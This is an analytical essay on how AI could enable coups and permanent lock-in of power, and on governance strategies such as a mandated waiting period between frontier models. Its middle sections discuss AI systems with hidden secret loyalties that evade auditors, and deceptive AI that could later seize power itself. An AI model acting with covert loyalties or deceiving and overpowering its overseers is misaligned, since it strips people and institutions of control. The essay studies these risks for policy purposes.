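Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need, and with it one of the main checks on anyone who tries to seize power.

South Korea shows how soldiers can check a leader by not carrying out an order that obedient machines might have followed. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators reached the chamber and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law less than three hours later. The commander of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the legislators out.

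But human refusal is an unreliable check. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders obeyed.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could take the place of willing supporters:

- Singular loyalty. Leaders replace their staff with AI systems that openly answer to them alone.
- Secret loyalty. AI systems appear to serve an institution but covertly serve one person, most likely an executive of the laboratory that built them.
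- Exclusive access. A few people have far more capable AI than everybody else and use it for strategy, persuasion or weapons research.

Singular and secret loyalty become dangerous once armies and governments rely on AI, while exclusive access could be dangerous even before then. These dangers do not require a fully automated army. Davidson explains why in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), using the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of military coups. Soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. A minority can therefore win if everyone else believes the outcome is settled and does not intervene.

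*Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this to democracies. Democracies guard against coups mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and the many offices that can block a decision. All three safeguards depend on a plotter needing many people to cooperate.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) extends the argument from soldiers to workers. Rich and powerful people have accepted public education and democratic institutions partly because they depended on everyone else's labour. If AI and robots ended that dependence, the rich and powerful would have less reason to keep either. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

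Oil states are a partial test, because their rulers can govern without their citizens' taxes. Davidson and his co-authors note that such governments often become less accountable. But oil money did not keep the Shah of Iran in power in 1979 or Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, since both still needed people to fight for them. Automating the army would probably protect a ruler more than automating the economy.

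### Whom would the machines obey?

Revolutionary leaders lost power to their comrades more often than to crowds, and AI would change leaders' relationships with their comrades too. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone who seized power with human help could later replace even close allies with AI. Svolik's theory that a dictator's allies must act against him before he grows too strong suggests that they would then have less time to do so.

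The ruler might still depend on whoever maintains the machines. In the earlier example of the guardianship dilemma, controlling the state was worth 100, so a general with a 40 per cent chance of a successful coup had to receive a share worth at least 40. If loyal machines cut his chance to 5 per cent, a share worth 5 would be enough. But if the engineer who updates the machines has a 40 per cent chance of turning them against the ruler, the ruler must give the engineer a share worth at least 40. The ruler escapes the dilemma only when AI can also build, repair and check the machines.

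Foreign enemies might also take control of an automated army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, observes that a successful cyberattack on such an army would give the attacker control of it as well as disabling it.

The members of a small group would also have to agree on whom the AI obeys. If it obeys one of them, the others are no safer than Stalin's colleagues were. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people with different aims could instead design AI systems to embody a compromise and give them the power to enforce it. Ahmed Ben Bella and Houari Boumédiène might have accepted such an arrangement, since each would have had less reason to strike first. AI could therefore help a group stay together or help one member get rid of the rest, depending on who controlled the systems when the bargaining began.

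### Better information

During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese local officials greatly overstated their harvests, and the state took grain that villagers needed to eat. Leaders with AI that estimated harvests from satellite images would be harder to deceive. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects leaders with advanced AI to make fewer unforced errors and to be less likely to lose power by mistake.

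Closer surveillance would also help a ruler find the hidden opponents whom Kuran described. But people who know they are being watched have more reason to hide what they think. And if developers train AI to please the ruler, it could mislead him as the officials misled Mao.

Better information would help most with policies whose effects people can already foresee. Lenin could have learned from any village that peasants would plant less if his government seized their surplus, but nobody could have told him how a modern state would work without professional officials, because no country had tried it.

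### Outliving the founder

Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Most dictators would still lose power in some other way.

That estimate leaves the other dangers in place, and AI might reduce several at once. Suppose a ruler has an 8 per cent chance each year of losing power to rivals and a 2 per cent chance of dying. He will rule for about 10 years on average (1 ÷ 0.10). Removing only the risk of death would raise the average to 12.5 years, removing only the rivals would raise it to 50, and removing both would let him rule indefinitely in this example.

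Founders could also try to preserve their aims after their deaths. MacAskill describes how a dominant government might do this with a constitution. The government would train an AI system to enforce the text, give it authority over the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. Later versions would learn new things and might drift from the original, so the government would restart the original from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton in person what the American constitution means.

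Copying protects very well against random damage. If each of five copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in a given year, most of them will be corrupted in about one year in 100,000. But copying doesn't help with a mistake in the original, because every copy will contain it.

Drift through learning is harder to prevent. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest frequently resetting the systems, having several of them vote on hard cases, and shielding them from arguments that might change their values. In the extreme, a government could stop technological progress so that no unfamiliar questions came up. They think these measures are more likely than not to be enough, but admit they cannot rule out every source of drift.

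Lock-in could also be expensive. If a government wanted one AI system to watch each person constantly, they put the hardware cost at about $10 an hour per person at 2022 prices. That is roughly $88,000 a year, nearly seven times the world's average income. Computing prices have fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years later the annual cost per person could be about $300 to $15,000. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

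### From ten years to for ever

A ruler would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then uses those twenty to gain forty more. He calls this lock-in escape velocity.

Whether a regime can hold power for ever depends on how quickly its risk of falling declines. If the risk is 20 per cent in the first period and halves in each period after that, the regime has about a 65 per cent chance of never falling. If the risk instead stopped declining at one in a thousand per year, half of all such regimes would fall within about 700 years and almost none would last 10,000. Lasting for ever therefore requires the risk to keep shrinking towards zero, and nothing in the record of human institutions comes close to showing that this is possible.

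MacAskill answers the objection that everything else in history has eventually changed by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows that past change doesn't rule out future stability, but it gives no reason to expect stability soon. His reasons for expecting it are specific changes, such as rulers who do not age and citizens whom the rulers have designed to approve of them. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case.

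*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment to explain why the available means of correction would fail. The case that they would fail is fairly strong for strikes, mutinies and coups, which all depend on people who can withhold their work. It is weaker for foreign competition and for rulers who change their minds.

### Would the AI share the ruler's aims?

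A ruler who dismissed his human supporters would depend entirely on AI systems that he might not understand. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, argued that this should deter plotters at AI companies. A company that trained an AI system to hide its loyalty would know that such deception was possible, and should wonder whether the system was deceiving the company too. Even a 5 per cent chance of that would make the plot a bad gamble for executives who already live comfortably.

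Davidson answered that the company could have better tests than outsiders, so a system that fooled those outsiders might not fool the company. He also expects companies to release powerful systems widely despite some risk of misalignment, and thinks a secret loyalty might not add much to that risk. He conceded that a plotter would need to spread the systems faster than rival companies did, and that a company worried about misalignment might hesitate to do so.

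Filan's argument would probably deter cautious people more than reckless ones, and people who seize power are often reckless. The public would still be in danger if a plotter wrongly trusted the AI. Davidson and colleagues expect that a coup using deceptive AI might succeed for a time, until the AI took power for itself.

Finnveden and his co-authors think a locked-in government would face an easier version of the alignment problem, because it could use AI with no more than human-level ability and take its time testing it. This is reasonable for a government with no serious rivals, but a group still fighting for control would have to rush the testing.

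### Aims that change, and rules that don't

Rulers often revise their aims while in power. Lenin brought back a market in grain in 1921, and Japan's leaders after 1868 gave up the aim of expelling foreigners. A ruler who lived for centuries might do this many times, and so hold power without fixing any particular aim.

A dictator might even improve after taking power. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects people who seize power to be worse than average, but notes that a secure, rich ruler has less reason to mistreat others. MacAskill accepts that a dictator could reconsider or hand over power, but thinks a change of course is less likely than in an open society because a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees. Mao's last years support MacAskill's view, since Mao stood by the Cultural Revolution until he died.

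If a ruler fixed his aims, he would get what his instructions required, which might not be what he hoped for. Fixing good rules carries the same danger, since Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions that were easy to amend tended to last longer. AI that refused to help a president override a constitution could still protect a democracy. But Filan worried that countries could become too stable if AI always enforced the law, since the United States began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson agreed that a government that automated its army would have to decide beforehand, at least implicitly, which side the machines would support in a constitutional crisis.

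### Presidents are better placed than laboratory chiefs

Executives of AI companies get the best systems before heads of state do, but heads of state start ahead in nearly every other respect. They already command the army, and officials are used to following their orders. In an emergency, courts and legislatures often let them act first and review their decisions later. A company relies on chips, electricity and legal permission, all of which a government can cut off. It also relies on staff, who may side against its board, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

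The two would also run different risks of discovery. Davidson told AXRP that a company would have to hide loyalties in its systems so well that nobody found them even years later. A president could openly demand obedient AI and claim a legitimate reason at each step. Hugo Chávez dismantled Venezuela's checks on presidential power openly, without AI. He won the presidency in 1998 and replaced the constitution the next year. In 2004, his allies enlarged the supreme court and filled it with supporters.

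LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* starts from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive and weaken the other branches of government unless policy prevents it. Fast-moving threats would justify more use of emergency powers, and AI would make surveillance, law enforcement and propaganda cheaper. Hadshar, quoted by Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubts that checks that evolved to work at human speed will keep up with AI, and thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup.

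Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 per cent, and called the number very made up. He reasoned that a coup would need perhaps two uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40 per cent, which gives 16 per cent. He then wondered whether 10 per cent was too low, because a coup could come through either a company or the government. The guess is useful mainly as a sign of how seriously he takes the danger. He thought the risk was higher in China and Russia, whose leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power.

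### Rival states

Controlling one country does not give a group control of the world. Ali Khamenei faced few domestic checks, but foreign strikes killed him. Finnveden and colleagues make their strongest claim, of stability for millions of years, only for an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and arm.

Competition also limits which aims a ruler can pursue. Only a ruler without rivals could safely halt research to keep the government's values from drifting. Otherwise, the government would fall behind any rival that continued its research, as Japan fell behind before 1853.

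In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant expected reckless international competition to continue after a coup in one country. Another replied that AI capable of a coup would already be very powerful, so a country with a big lead could probably soon end the international race too. That depends on the size of the lead. If two nuclear powers had similar AI, neither could easily remove the other's government. MacAskill points out that such a stalemate might last if defence remained much easier than attack. Several regimes could then each become locked in at home.

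### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues want laboratories and governments to adopt safeguards before AI is capable enough to help with a coup. They propose that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI, and that no single person control enough military AI to seize the state. Auditors should check for secret loyalties, and laboratories should have security that even their own executives cannot bypass. Governments should buy military AI from several independent suppliers and avoid putting all advanced AI into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

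They admit that a determined leader might remove many of these safeguards, but reply that some, such as the terms of a contract, can't be changed without another party's consent. They also think that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared, and that even powerful people should want limits if they don't yet know who will come out ahead.

The point about opportunity is the most convincing because it means a safeguard can work without being unbreakable. Consent is a weaker protection when one party is a government that can threaten the other. The shared interest in limits may also disappear once a leader knows he is ahead, so it is a better reason to act early than to expect the limits to hold.

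### How far do the historical rates carry over?

The rates from past revolutions should remain a fair guide while people command the armies and staff the ministries, as they still do in December 2026. They would be much less reliable in a state that had automated both. In Madagascar in 2025, protesters won after an army unit joined them, which could not have happened if the army had consisted of obedient machines. Insiders or popular uprisings caused nearly four fifths of the removals of dictators that Svolik counted, and AI could make both kinds of removal much rarer.

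AI could make regimes last much longer. Levitsky and Way's figure of 71 per cent surviving for thirty years implies that about 1.1 per cent of the remaining revolutionary regimes fall each year. At that rate, half would be gone after about 60 years. If AI cut that rate to a tenth, it would take about 600 years for half to fall.

The historical evidence on whether leaders achieve their aims applies better to advanced AI, because disobedience was only one reason revolutions missed their goals. Their leaders also disagreed, misjudged how people would respond and tried to build untested systems. Obedient AI would carry out leaders' plans more faithfully, even when those plans were bad.

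The historical odds also still apply to anyone now planning to be the one who controls the machines. Until a state automates its army, that person needs human allies, any of whom could take over first, as Boumédiène did in Algeria.

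## What strategies for AI governance follow from this history?

The history gives more support to narrow rules that bind every competitor than to plans that depend on the right people taking the lead. Such plans could still work, since individual leaders sometimes change outcomes, but supporters have reason to expect less from them.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the world to a ship in *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* (2021), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He describes five ways of trying to make life better on board:

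| Approach | What its supporters try to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rowing | Reach the current destination sooner, through science and economic growth | Funding basic research |
| Steering | Head somewhere better, by anticipating what is coming and acting early | Limiting climate change |
| Anchoring | Keep things as they are, or as they were a generation or two ago | Japan's limits on foreign contact after 1600 |
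| Equity | Make relations between the people on board fairer | Civil rights laws |
| Mutiny | Overturn the system by which the ship is run | The Bolsheviks' abolition of private property |

Karnofsky counts failed attempts as steering too, which the stricter test for revolutionaries does not.

He thinks such attempts have an unimpressive record, with communism the most embarrassing case. He knows of hardly any cases in which people foresaw a development more than 10 or 20 years ahead and did something useful about it. Possible exceptions include the protection of the ozone layer and the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. He favours steering anyway, mainly because he thinks the most important events, such as climate change and advanced AI, are now easier to foresee.

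Foresight alone has given people little control over events. Thomas Jefferson foresaw the split over slavery but could not prevent it. The early advocates of AI safety expected powerful AI long before most people did, but the race they feared happened anyway.

### Getting ahead and steering from there

One strategy is to help careful people lead the field, or hold the offices that govern it, and to rely on their judgement in hard decisions. This assumes that the danger is not fixed. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster. He adds in his September essay that refusing to build AI might leave it to authoritarian powers.

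In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei denies that his "Race to the Top" means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for pushing to be first.

Their disagreement depends on two effects that nobody has measured, which are how much a careful company lowers the risk if it leads and how much its presence makes other companies hurry. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent if an ordinary company leads and 10 per cent if a careful one does. If the careful company competes and has a 40 per cent chance of taking the lead, the overall risk falls to 16 per cent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20). But if the extra competition adds 5 points to the risk whoever leads, the total is 21 per cent, and the careful company should have stayed out.

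The research on leaders supports part of this strategy. Leaders matter most where nobody can stop them, so it would matter a great deal who ran a powerful laboratory or government with few checks on it. Choosing that person is difficult. Even after the fact, Easterly and Pennings could distinguish the contributions of only a few national leaders from luck, and anyone deciding whom to trust with advanced AI has much less to go on. The chosen person may also lose power, as many revolutionaries did, so a plan built around one person should work under their likely successor too.

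Even a company that gets ahead can slow down by only a few months in total before its closest rivals catch up. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He said their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months.

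### Narrow aims

David Manheim thinks Karnofsky's idea of steering combines two different things, seeing that something is going wrong and fixing it. He argues that seeing the problem is much easier, and that a grand scheme for fixing it is usually a bad sign. Marx's fear that capitalism would leave most people poor was not unreasonable, and Manheim thinks it might have come true without the labour movements that socialism helped to inspire. The communist states did their worst damage when their leaders were certain of their own plans.

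Abolitionists, civil rights campaigners and environmentalists also spotted real problems. Manheim argues that such movements did best when their goals were narrow and concrete, and became dangerous when they began from a theory of the whole system. He admits that his list of examples is short and biased, because people forget the movements that misread the world. Gamson's sample of American protest groups is better evidence for the same conclusion. In that sample, groups with modest aims did far better than those that wanted to displace their opponents.

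A narrow aim can lead to a large change. In 1787 the British campaigners against slavery decided to attack the slave trade first and slavery itself later, because they thought Parliament would more readily ban the trade than free people whom colonists claimed as property. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. This took 46 years, though, and rules for AI would have to come much faster.

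Manheim also warns that reformers misjudge how hard others are working for or against the same change. If many groups are already working on a problem, one more campaign adds little, and if powerful groups oppose a sensible plan, it may fail. He judged it safer to oppose risky experiments on viruses than to try to slow AI. His own argument suggests that this depends on the proposal, since a law that sets a waiting period of a certain number of days is far more concrete than a general call to slow down AI.

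The weakness of this strategy is that a narrow rule may be too small to matter. Companies could accept outside evaluators, publish safety reports and keep every other modest promise without slowing the race.

### Changing what competition rewards

A better head of an AI lab or a well-drafted rule may achieve little if those who are cautious fall behind their competitors. *The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) argues that blind forces have shaped most of history. Today these include markets, arms races and the spread of ideas, which can produce results that nobody chose. Factory farming, for example, grew out of many people separately wanting to eat meat. People have also deliberately tried to shape the world, as with the American constitution, the United Nations and the internet. Some of these attempts partly succeeded, but all had important consequences that nobody expected.

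Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think deliberate choice could eventually become the main influence on outcomes. That would require a powerful person or coalition to foresee new forces before they took hold, care about the distant future and coordinate well enough to act. The change would probably be permanent, like lock-in, because whoever was steering could stop rival forces from emerging. A democracy with well-informed voters could do the steering, as could many separate groups that had become good at negotiating their way out of arms races, so it would not require a single ruler.

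AI could make this easier. An AI system could inspect a rival's laboratory, report only whether the rival had kept an agreement, and then be deleted along with any secrets it had seen. AI could also make this harder if AI-run businesses competed so fiercely that nobody could pursue anything but efficiency and growth.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control in this second way without anyone seizing power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need them. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so companies mostly produce what people want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

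If AI could do most of this work better, companies and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. Wages would shrink, and governments would come to depend on taxes from AI companies. Elections might continue, but governments would have less to lose by ignoring voters. Fixing one problem could make another worse. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, people would have enough to live on, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

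*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for leaving out mechanisms. This criticism applies more to the later stages, in which people permanently lose their influence, than to the earlier ones, where wages and taxes provide a clear mechanism. But the historical support for even the earlier stages is mixed. Governments that live on oil money often become less accountable, but Norway, which discovered its oil in 1969, is still one of the most democratic countries in the world, and its parliament and courts were strong before the money arrived. Countries that want to stay democratic should therefore strengthen such institutions before their governments rely on AI.

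How much time they have depends on how large an advantage AI gives. Suppose AI-run companies hold a tenth of a market and grow by 10 per cent a year, while companies run by people grow by 5 per cent. The AI-run companies would take about 95 years to reach nine tenths of the market. If they grew by 30 per cent a year, they would take about 21 years.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more a company or country gains by evading it. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping people's loss of influence.

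Rules can nevertheless change what competition rewards. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) makes this argument about companies that use AI, drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources. In an invented example, two laboratories each decide whether to pause for safety checks. If both pause, each gains 3. If both rush, each gains 1. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each laboratory does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and each gains 1 instead of 3.

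With a fine of 4 for rushing, each laboratory does better by pausing, whatever the other does, if inspectors catch more than a quarter of offenders. With a fine of 2, they would have to catch more than half. Neither laboratory needs a more careful chief executive for this to work. Chinese families gave up footbinding through a similar change in incentives when they pledged to stop together, but they could more easily see who had kept the pledge.

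### Nobody in charge

Robin Hanson is more doubtful about what reformers can achieve. In *No One Rules The World*, he argues that people mostly act locally, for their own ends, and that the large organisations they need to act together are often weak, expensive and out of control. He suggests that audiences who expect the public to revolt against an unwelcome future assume that outcomes are a weighted average of what everyone wants. Hanson suspects that people overlook the obstacles to acting together because they know so few details about the future that its choices look simple.

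If he is right, plans that need worldwide agreement are unlikely to succeed, and it makes more sense to prepare for AI that will arrive whether or not most people want it.

The history of arms control suggests that he is right about the difficulty, but that agreement is sometimes possible. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relies on inspections, is probably part of the reason. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it.

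Inspection cannot explain the whole difference, because nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants that are hard to hide. AI falls somewhere in between, because inspectors could find the enormous data centres needed to train the largest models, but a company could conceal how it used a model inside them.

### Movements that defeat their own aims

A failed attempt to coordinate could leave the world worse off. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, worries that movements often bring about the opposite of what they want, which he calls pessimization. A movement's ideas may help people who have other goals, especially if the movement has few practical proposals of its own. One of his examples is that early warnings about AI helped to start AI companies. A movement may also sabotage itself, perhaps because its leaders would lose their standing if the problem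 went away. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) claims that activists who wanted to slow AI have so far only accelerated it.

*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that familiar causes are enough to explain such cases: movements lose, make mistakes and attract opportunists. In one of its examples, protesters who want to stop an oil company from building a refinery on a wetland may need the support of people who love the countryside and people who simply dislike noise. Some of those allies may later oppose a solar farm, in which case the protesters would have helped build a lobby against clean energy, though their choice was reasonable at the time. Revolutionary coalitions that agree only on whom to remove have the same problem.

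The essay also argues that critics should compare a movement with the one that would probably have replaced it, rather than with a flawless one. By this standard, it rates the Bolsheviks as worse than the average replacement and the AI safety movement as much better. This is the right comparison because it measures what the movement changed, but it depends on guesses about what other people would have done in its place.

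Ngo accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that people could use the concept to demoralise anyone who tries something and fails, and said that it would count against the idea if he could not describe the mechanisms more precisely.

Counting how many failed movements left their cause worse off than before would help settle whether Ngo is right. If so, the share should be large, whereas if these are ordinary failures, most failed movements should have left their cause roughly where it was. Gamson recorded which groups won new advantages, but not which ones set their cause back. Until somebody makes such a count, reformers can at least ask who else might use their proposal, and for what.

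### A waiting period, tested against all four views

Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. This proposal is specific enough to test these views against each other. A government agency could extend the wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety research.

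Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that once AI is improving itself, it might need only six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

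The wait would delay development by less than its full length, because a company could keep working with its older model in the meantime. Suppose the next model takes six months to develop with the old model's help, but only three with the new one's. During a 90-day wait the company does half the work, and the new model then helps finish the rest in about 45 days. Development takes about 135 days instead of 90, so the wait adds 45. If the new model made research ten times faster, the wait would add about 81 days. The rule would therefore slow development only slightly while AI gave researchers modest help, and much more once AI did most of the research.

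The four views lead to different predictions:

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful leaders can steer | Anthropic keeps its wait even when this is costly, and rivals adopt one without a law | Anthropic shortens the wait, or widens the exemption, when a rival catches up |
| Narrow aims do better | Lawmakers adopt a fixed wait sooner than a general limit on AI's abilities, and it slows development | Companies obey the rule and develop models as fast as before |
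| Competition decides | Voluntary waits stay short or disappear, but an enforced wait for every company lasts | Rivals voluntarily adopt waits of 60 days or more and keep them |
| Nobody rules the world | No enforced wait ever covers both American and Chinese companies | Both governments enforce one for several years at real cost to their companies |

The limited evidence so far fits the view about competition best. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic chose, which makes sense if waiting alone puts a company at a much greater disadvantage than waiting when its competitors do too. But Anthropic adopted its wait voluntarily, which gives some support to the view that careful leaders can steer. It announced the wait only on 30 November 2026, so nobody can yet say whether it will last.

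Outsiders cannot currently check whether Anthropic keeps to the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research and which makes models more capable. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, Amodei says in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. To enforce the wait, the evaluators would also need the power to reject a company's claim that its work was exempt.

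The law would have to define "much more powerful" carefully. Suppose the wait applied only to models at least 20 per cent better than the one before, on some agreed measure. A company could then train four models in a row, each 19 per cent better than the last, and double its models' ability without waiting. Comparing each new model with the last one that had gone through the wait would close this loophole.

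A fixed wait also ends on schedule even if the company has learned nothing. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes another of Amodei's ideas, checkpoints at which a company would have to show that a model had certain safety properties before going further. Checkpoints address safety more directly than a wait does, but an inspector can count days much more easily than judge whether a model is safe. A law could start with the wait and add checkpoints as safety tests improve.

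An agency with the power to extend the wait could also abuse that power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. The objection is serious because a government could use long extensions to punish a company that had refused to help it. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by limiting each extension, making the agency publish its reasons and letting companies appeal to a court.

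The rule could also backfire in the way Ngo fears, if American companies waited and Chinese ones did not. Suppose the American lead is nine months and both countries' companies would otherwise advance at the same speed. The lead would last six generations of models if each wait adds 45 days, and about three if each adds 81. The United States could therefore begin without China, but it would have to use the time to negotiate.

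Nobody knows whether 60 or 90 days is the right wait. Constitutions that were easy to amend tended to last longer, which is a reason to let lawmakers or the agency change the number of days without renegotiating the whole law. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A state could then try a longer wait first.

Supporters of a wait may not get to choose when lawmakers take it up. The protest groups Gamson studied tended to win their successes during national crises, and AI companies accepted outside evaluators soon after the Hugging Face break-in. If supporters had already agreed on the length of the wait, the threshold and the inspectors' powers, they would be ready when the next serious incident made lawmakers look for a bill.
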